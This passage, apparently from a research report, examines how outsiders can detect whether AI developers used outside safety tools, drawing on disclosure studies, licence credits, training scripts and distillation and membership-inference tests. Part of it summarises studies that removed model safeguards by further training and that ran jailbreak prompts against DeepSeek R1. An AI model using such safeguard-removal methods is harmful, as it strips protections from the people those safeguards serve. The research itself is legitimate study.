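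The first is AI help with academic writing. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) estimated from the wording of papers how much of the text came from AI, then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for a declaration of AI use. It found 76 papers with one. For early 2025, it estimated the ratio of detected to declared use at about 40 to 1, which means about 2.5% of detected use was declared.

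That figure is rough. The detection method works on groups of papers, so it can't identify individual authors who used AI without declaring it, and it may mistake formulaic or non-native English for AI text. The search for declarations covered only the methods and acknowledgements sections. Still, the method is the right one. About two thirds of the papers with a declaration appeared in journals with an AI policy, and about 70% of all the journals studied had one. Unless the sample differed a lot from the journals as a whole, having a policy made little difference to whether authors declared AI use.

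A closer case is AI companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which a company explains how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions and checked whether the company's own account of each revision identified every material change. The companies fully identified 36% of the changes, or 70% if partial descriptions count. A language model did the first round of coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. Zhu could see what the companies had left out because both versions were public, but outsiders can't make that comparison for a filter on a private server.

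Some software licences make credit compulsory. MIT, for example, requires anyone who redistributes the work to keep its copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of applications and identified thousands that load an AI model. Where the model had a complete notice, only 5.75% of the applications kept it. An application could drop the notice and still name the model somewhere else, so this figure isn't quite the share of applications that name their model. But it suggests that requiring credit achieves little if nobody enforces the requirement.

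The last method is to ask developers. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the team contacted 19 developers, and 14 sent reports. These 14 scored an average of 58 out of 100 and gave previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. If each of those indicators earned a point, about 71% of what the companies disclosed was already public. For three of them (AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer), the share was about half, according to Wan and colleagues. Both figures probably overstate naming rates, because they leave out whatever the companies kept secret even when asked.

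The next table shows what each rate would mean for a safety tool that half of developers use.

| Source | What people could have disclosed | Share disclosed | Chance of use after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Use of AI in writing papers | About 2.5% | 49% |
| Jewitt and colleagues | Copyright notice of a model in an application | 5.75% | 49% |
| Zhu, strict count | Changes to safety frameworks | 36% | 39% |
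| Zhu, lenient count | Same | 70% | 23% |
| *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Information that companies gave when asked | About 71% | 22% |

None of these naming rates is for guard models or red-teaming tools, and they vary too much to average. But even at the highest rate, there would be a more than one-in-five chance that a developer uses a tool it doesn't mention.

Researchers could estimate directly, at fairly low cost, how often developers name the outside tools they use. They could ask developers in confidence which tools they use for training, testing and filtering, and compare the answers with what the developers have published. They would need many answers for a precise estimate. If 12 companies said they used Llama Guard and 4 had named it, the estimate would be 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 61%. Companies willing to answer are probably also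 more open in their documents, which would push the estimate up.

Later disclosures are a second source of evidence. DeepSeek's first R1 paper named no outside safety tool, but the company later reported using two benchmarks and GPT-4o as a judge. DeepSeek may have run those tests after the first paper came out, so this may not be a naming rate of zero out of three.

Any estimate also depends on which documents the researcher reads. Xu and colleagues scored how much evidence developers disclosed about ethical matters such as privacy, labour and emissions. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average was 1.77 from model cards alone and 2.82 once they followed the links to technical reports and other documents. The cards alone also gave the wrong trend. Among the large changes between releases, they showed 14 declines and 7 improvements, while the fuller set of documents showed 7 declines and 16 improvements.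 A language model did the scoring, which didn't cover safety tools. Even so, a naming rate measured from cards will be lower than one measured from everything a developer has published, so researchers should use a rate measured from the same kinds of documents they search.

### When silence is bad news

An argument from economics would make this estimating unnecessary for some kinds of information. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and can print it on the box or print something vaguer, such as "at least six apples", but can't lie.

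A buyer who sees a box labelled "at least six" should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. Sellers who expect buyers to think this way will print the true number, even if it is low. Economists call this process unravelling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide any fact about a product but can't misstate one. Buyers assume that whatever he hides is unfavourable, so he does best to reveal everything. In safety reporting, every developer with something good to report would then report it. The naming rate would be 1, and silence would mean the developer had nothing good to report.

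Milgrom's argument assumes that disclosure is free and that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A developer with only a page to fill would do the same, and a reader of a card full of coding scores could reasonably suspect that the safety scores were less impressive.

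The first problem with the argument is that disclosure has a cost. Suppose each apple is worth a penny, every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and printing a label costs 10 pence. A seller with 5 apples would lose money by labelling the box. Sellers with more than 20 apples will print a label and the rest won't, so an unlabelled box contains 10 apples on average, and buyers will pay 10 pence for it. A seller with exactly 20 apples makes 10 pence with or without a label. If a label cost 30 pence, the cut-off would rise to 60 apples and the price of an unlabelled box to 30 pence. Verrecchia proved the general result in 1983. As Richardson (2001) summarises it in *Discretionary Disclosure*, the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better the news has to be before a company will disclose it.

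Unravelling also fails when outsiders don't know whether the seller has any information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect the company's earnings. One explanation he gave is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. In the apple example, suppose labels are free again but half the sellers never counted. An unlabelled box may now come from a seller who doesn't know how many apples are in it, so buyers will pay about 41 pence for it. Any seller who counted fewer than 41 apples will keep quiet and pass for someone who never counted. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a similar example in which product tests are sometimes inconclusive, so buyers can't tell whether a silent seller got a bad result.

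Real markets tend to resemble these cases more than Grossman's. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes unravelling as often incomplete in practice. For example, makers of healthy food use voluntary nutrition labels, while makers of unhealthy food often don't. The paper predicts the same pattern for voluntary model cards, which developers can fill with their best results.

### Does a silent card mean no safety work?

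Both exceptions apply to model cards. A proper safety report takes time, and it may reveal things a developer wants to keep secret. When a card doesn't mention a safety test, readers can't tell whether the developer never ran one or ran one and disliked the result. A third problem is that unravelling starts only if the best sellers earn more by disclosing, and in the survey of 500 Hugging Face models, downloads had almost no relation to the amount of safety vocabulary in the cards.

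The argument applies even less to the names of tools. Every buyer prefers more apples, but developers and readers have no agreed ranking of Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and a filter built in-house. A Chinese company might expect either praise or trouble for using an American guard model. Without a ranking, readers can't assume the worst case because they don't know what it is.

Test results can be ranked, so the theory should work better for them. Zhu's data offer a rough check on whether silence is bad news. Companies failed to fully identify 70% of the changes that weakened their safety frameworks and 52% of those that strengthened them. About 75% of all changes were weakenings, so by these figures a change that a company didn't fully identify had about an 80% chance of being a weakening. Silence was bad news, but readers who already knew how common weakenings were would have learned little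 from it.

When a model card doesn't mention safety, the chance that the developer did safety work anyway depends heavily on who the developer is. If 90% of large companies do some safety training or testing and half of those write about it, a large company whose card doesn't mention safety would still have an 82% chance of having done the work. Among hobbyists who adapt open-weight models at home, perhaps only 20% do such work. If half of those write about it, a hobbyist whose card doesn't mention safety would have an 11% chance of having done it.

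Two cases fit the estimate for large companies. xAI published Grok 4's model card, which included the safety tests, six weeks after releasing the model. DeepSeek put almost nothing about safety in R1's card, although it had trained the model for harmlessness. These cases came to light only because the developers later disclosed more, so they can't show how often silent companies have done nothing.

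R1 also shows why readers should separate safety work from its results. The model had safety training that its card didn't mention, yet its downloadable version still scored poorly on safety.

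## Which other public traces can show that a tool was used?

A developer that leaves a safety tool out of its model card may have named it in a research paper, used it in a published script or credited it to satisfy a licence. Outsiders can also examine the finished model for signs of what it was trained on. Most of this evidence concerns training and testing, and much of it comes from the few developers that publish their code. Download counts are almost no help because they don't show who downloaded a tool or why.

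### Papers by a developer's own staff

A company's research papers can establish any of the five roles, because researchers can state exactly what they did with a tool. Alibaba, for example, disclosed in its Qwen3Guard paper that it had trained on WildJailbreak. But such papers usually describe one experiment, and the company may train its main products differently.

A paper may also name a tool without naming the model behind it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which helped make WildJailbreak, also made DR Tulu, a model for research questions. The main text of the DR Tulu paper says that OpenAI's models generated the training data, but an appendix mentions further examples from ScholarQA, another Ai2 system. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) reports that ScholarQA's code calls Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default.

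### Code and scripts

Training scripts are the best evidence of what went into a model, because a script has to identify the data and models it loads rather than describe them with a phrase like "diverse datasets".

Adhikesaven and colleagues built ModSleuth, a system of AI agents, to search these traces on a large scale. It reads the papers, cards and code behind a model, lists every model and dataset the developer relied on, and then repeats the process for each item on the list. The team ran it on four unusually open models: Ai2's Olmo 3 and DR Tulu, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies that another AI model confirmed against the cited evidence, compared with 314 for the best general-purpose system. The researchers had first tried searching by hand, but their list was still incomplete after many hours on a single model. For most steps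 in a model's development, they found evidence in only one kind of source, so a search of cards alone would have missed a lot.

Olmo 3, an American model, is a documented case of use across borders. Ai2 mentions in its paper that it used Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, as a judge. The training scripts show that Qwen graded answers during reinforcement learning on prompts that had no checkable answer. The grading wasn't specifically about safety, but a safety judge would leave the same kind of evidence. Adhikesaven and colleagues list WildGuard, Ai2's own guard model, among the 13 Ai2 models that Olmo 3 depends on. They count anything from a training input to an evaluation as a dependency, so the entry alone doesn't show how WildGuard was used.

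Public files can also show how a developer filtered its training data. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 partly on mathematical web pages selected by a classifier that had learned from ratings by Meta's Llama 3. The SmolLM3 card doesn't mention Llama. Adhikesaven and colleagues found the connection only because the dataset and the classifier had their own public cards. Similar records could reveal that a developer used a guard model to clean its training data.

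The main weakness is that most developers publish no training code. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, the European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists a paper and a model card but no code. Adhikesaven and colleagues call their counts a lower bound and warn that a model may seem to have few dependencies because its developer disclosed little. A published script may also contain a tool the developer tried once and dropped.

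### Licence credits

Some licences, including those for Meta's Llama models, require users to credit the model they built on. A credit shows that a company used the model in a product or in training. A Llama Guard credit on a chatbot's website would be one of the few public signs that the chatbot has a live filter.

Companies don't always give credit. In March 2026 Cursor, an American maker of coding software, released a model called Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's licence requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display a credit prominently, and Cursor's reported revenue was above that, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation*. Cursor acknowledged Kimi only after others found the connection. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model*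 (2026) attributes the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model, while eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) attributes it to users who noticed references to Kimi.

Moonshot first raised a possible breach of the licence, then congratulated Cursor. In a statement that the blogger Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". A private contract may replace the public terms, so a missing credit proves neither that a company didn't use a model nor that it broke the licence. Outsiders could also find traces of Composer 2's foreign base because it was a whole model, whereas a test set or a data filter would have been much harder to spot.

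Licences can also change which tools developers choose. The Llama 3 licence, as Adhikesaven and colleagues quote it, forbids using Llama's output to improve other language models. When Ai2 built Olmo 3, it kept only the reasoning samples in one Nvidia dataset that were made without Llama models, and it remade other datasets with Qwen models instead of Llama. Ai2, an American developer, apparently chose a Chinese model because of its licence terms, so using a foreign tool doesn't show that a developer prefers the standards built into it.

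### Referee files and replies to surveys

Referees and index compilers can ask what a developer left out, and a direct answer can establish any role a tool played. DeepSeek's safety report followed such questions, and part of the effect shows in its preprint. Unlike the first version, the current version of *DeepSeek-R1* has an ethics and safety statement that refers readers to the full report. In it DeepSeek compares the model's own safety with that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and warns that further training by others could weaken its protections. Anyone can compare old and new versions of a preprint, even if the referees' letters are private. However, a referee file covers only what the referees thought to ask.

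Survey replies currently don't help trace tool use by Chinese developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't submit reports for the Stanford CRFM index, so its entries on them can't reveal tools the companies hadn't disclosed.

A reply can also be honest but wrong. When Adhikesaven and colleagues talked to developers about what ModSleuth had found, the developers had not known about some of the dependencies in models they had built.

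### Tests by outsiders

Reports by evaluators and regulators lead to the most mistakes, because they name a developer alongside a tool that the developer may never have used. These reports show that someone other than the developer ran a test. In two studies of DeepSeek's models, a reader could easily mistake the tester's tool for the developer's.

The first is *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), by Zhang, Lei and colleagues at the state-owned telecommunications company China Unicom. They tested R1 and V3 with CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese benchmark that follows a government standard for generative AI services. One part has multiple-choice questions about recognising risky content, and the other has risky questions that a model should refuse. Its topics include discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of official values.

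| Model | Correct on multiple-choice questions | Risky questions refused | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4% | 67.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.2% | 59.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 91.1% | 73.8% | 0.2% |

R1 was worse than V3 at recognising risky content but refused more often, and both were behind Alibaba's older model on these two measures. This study is not evidence that DeepSeek checks its models against a Chinese government standard, although a search for "DeepSeek" and "CHiSafetyBench" might suggest that it does. DeepSeek may well do so, but it doesn't list CHiSafetyBench in its own safety report.

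China Unicom's follow-up, *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), could mislead people even more, because it also covers work to make DeepSeek's models safer. Safety training added to a modified version is the work of whoever modified it, even if the version still has "DeepSeek" in its name.

The second study, *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), comes from the American research organisation FAR.AI. It tested whether further training could remove the safeguards from four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The researchers took harmful examples from SafeRLHF, the Peking University dataset, and measured the results with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with its own judge. Before the further training, the models refused almost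 everything, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%.

The study's subtitle mentions DeepSeek R1, but the team retrained only the smaller model. FAR.AI chose both the dataset and the test, so neither is evidence of DeepSeek's methods. The study does document an American organisation using a Chinese safety dataset, though it did so to remove safeguards.

Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier test in which Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 HarmBench prompts on R1 and reported that it blocked none. Someone who mistook this for DeepSeek's own test would have concluded that DeepSeek used HarmBench. That was true, as DeepSeek disclosed months later, but the outside test was not evidence for it.

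An outside report is better evidence when it describes what the developer's staff did, as the University of Maryland's announcement did for Meta and PropensityBench. Even then, a tool's maker has a reason to advertise a famous user. Regulators could know much more, but the published results from CAICT, China's state-backed tester, mostly omit even the models' names.

### Evidence from a model's behaviour

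Researchers can also look for evidence in the model itself. A model tends to predict text it was trained on more accurately than other text. In membership inference, researchers use this tendency to judge whether a text was in the training data. The same idea can show whether a developer trained one model on another model's answers.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. They put public questions to several candidate teachers, such as R1 or Claude, and collect the answers. They then measure how surprising each answer is to the suspect model and to the earlier version, as an average per token (the loss):

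score for a teacher = earlier version's loss − suspect model's loss

Suppose the score is 0.30 for teacher A and 0.05 for teacher B. The suspect model's writing has moved much closer to A's, so A is the more likely teacher. The comparison is unreliable without the suspect model's earlier version, because some teachers write text that is easy for any model to predict.

The team trained 19 small models on answers from known teachers, and the method picked the right teacher out of four every time. It also picked R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of seven public models, six of which DeepSeek had made from R1. In one experiment, 32 training answers were enough to produce the signal, so even a small safety dataset might leave a signal.

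Deciding whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher is harder. The team set a minimum margin for this using models whose history it knew. The result was correct in 83% of cases when the teacher was one of those used to set the margin, but in only 61% when it was not, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also fails if the teacher's reasoning is hidden. When the team used only R1's final answers, it did not correctly identify the teacher of any of the seven models. OpenAI doesn't show o1's full reasoning, so the method is weakest in the dispute that has attracted the most attention, over whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI.

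Rawat and colleagues tried it on that dispute anyway, using an older DeepSeek model as the earlier version. OpenAI's o1 and an early Qwen reasoning model ranked near the top of the candidates for R1's teacher, a result the researchers call preliminary. DeepSeek has admitted that its web data contained answers by OpenAI's models, which could explain some of the resemblance. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

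The team's second clue was o1's habit of using unusual characters. Models that the team had deliberately trained on o1's answers showed a gap of 0.06 to 0.07 on its measure of this habit, and R1 showed a gap of 0.94. R1's gap is more than ten times as large, which probably reflects the old comparison model more than copying.

Two other approaches need more control over the experiment. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained some models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. They caught every copy at a 2% false-alarm rate, but they tested only one teacher. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text. Researchers trained a second model on watermarked text and detected the pattern in about 80% of its output, against about 1.4%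 for models trained on unmarked text. The owner has to add the watermark before anyone copies the text, so this method can't settle questions about existing tools.

### Tests on safety data and refusals

Rawat and colleagues used maths and code questions. The most direct test on safety data, by Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) in *Genesis Steering*, had discouraging results. They studied Ai2's Tülu 3, whose public training data includes WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, the data behind WildGuard. They applied ten membership tests to examples from that data and from outside sets such as Do-Not-Answer and Anthropic's harmlessness data.

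They report the results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training example scores higher than a randomly chosen outside one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. For refusals, the tests reached 0.85 to 0.97 on Tülu, but they also reached 0.66 to 0.88 on a Llama model that, as far as outsiders know, had not been trained on any of the datasets. The scores therefore partly reflected the style of the answers. When the team compared WildGuardMix examples in Tülu's training data with examples of the same source and style that were not, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.54.

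A high score for WildJailbreak on a Qwen model could therefore mean only that the model had learned similar-sounding refusals. The tests could also miss real use, because Bodin and colleagues scored the answers, and a developer may borrow only a dataset's prompts. Alibaba took harmful prompts from WildJailbreak but trained on its own model's answers, and Meta did much the same with Anthropic's prompts for Llama Guard.

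Guard models leak a little of their training data. Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, recovered 19% of the conversations that a classifier for emotional distress had flagged, with a false-positive rate of 5%. This leakage is a privacy concern, but it is too weak to identify a guard model's sources one example at a time. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) covers whole datasets, but only medical and legal ones. *DebugLM* (2026) teaches a model to label the source of its behaviour and includes the Chinese safety set BeaverTails, but the method works only if the developer builds in the labels during training.

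Refusals also leave a recognisable pattern, at least in a model's internal activity. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) uses the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts as its fingerprint. This method matched all 76 modified models tested to the correct one of six original families. Fingerprints of unrelated models had a similarity close to 0, where 1 would be identical. A model that DeepSeek had trained from Llama 3.1 on R1's answers scored between 0.53 and 0.63 against four other descendants of the same Llama model. This supports the idea that the refusals of DeepSeek's smaller models come partly from Meta.

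The fingerprint identifies the parent model but not the safety data, and it requires the weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) uses a different comparison. Models trained separately on identical data scored higher for similarity (0.48) than models adapted from the same original (0.39), so a high score alone could come from either shared data or a shared parent.

None of these methods would show that a judge or a data filter was used. Adhikesaven and colleagues point out that filtering and judging leave little or no trace in a model's weights.

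### Ranking the traces

The table ranks the traces by how directly they show what the developer did.

| Role | Traces, strongest first | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cited only | Staff papers, referee files | A citation doesn't rule out unreported use |
| Someone else's run | Evaluators' reports, then staff papers that quote them | Testers may withhold the names of models or tools |
| Developer's own test | Staff papers, evaluation scripts, replies to referees or surveys, announcements by toolmakers | Tests that the developer never published |
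| Training | Training scripts, staff papers, replies to referees or surveys, licence credits, behavioural tests | Safety datasets and data filters in closed projects |
| Filter | Staff papers, replies to referees or surveys, licence credits | Anything the developer doesn't disclose |

Scripts are the best public evidence that a tool was used in training because they identify the data that the developer loaded. For testing, a paper with results is better evidence, since a script may be in a repository even if nobody ran it. Behavioural tests are the weakest evidence for training because they have worked mainly for identifying parent and teacher models, and the one closely related test on safety data did little better than chance.

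If a developer discloses nothing, no one has shown how to detect three uses of a safety tool from public traces: filtering a hosted service, cleaning private training data, and judging an unpublished test. An outsider could send the same messages to a chat service and to a private copy of Llama Guard, then compare what each one blocked. But the service's own model would refuse some messages, and its operator might have changed Llama Guard's categories, so a poor match would prove little. Finding the same unusual mistakes in both would be better evidence, but none of the studies above tried this.
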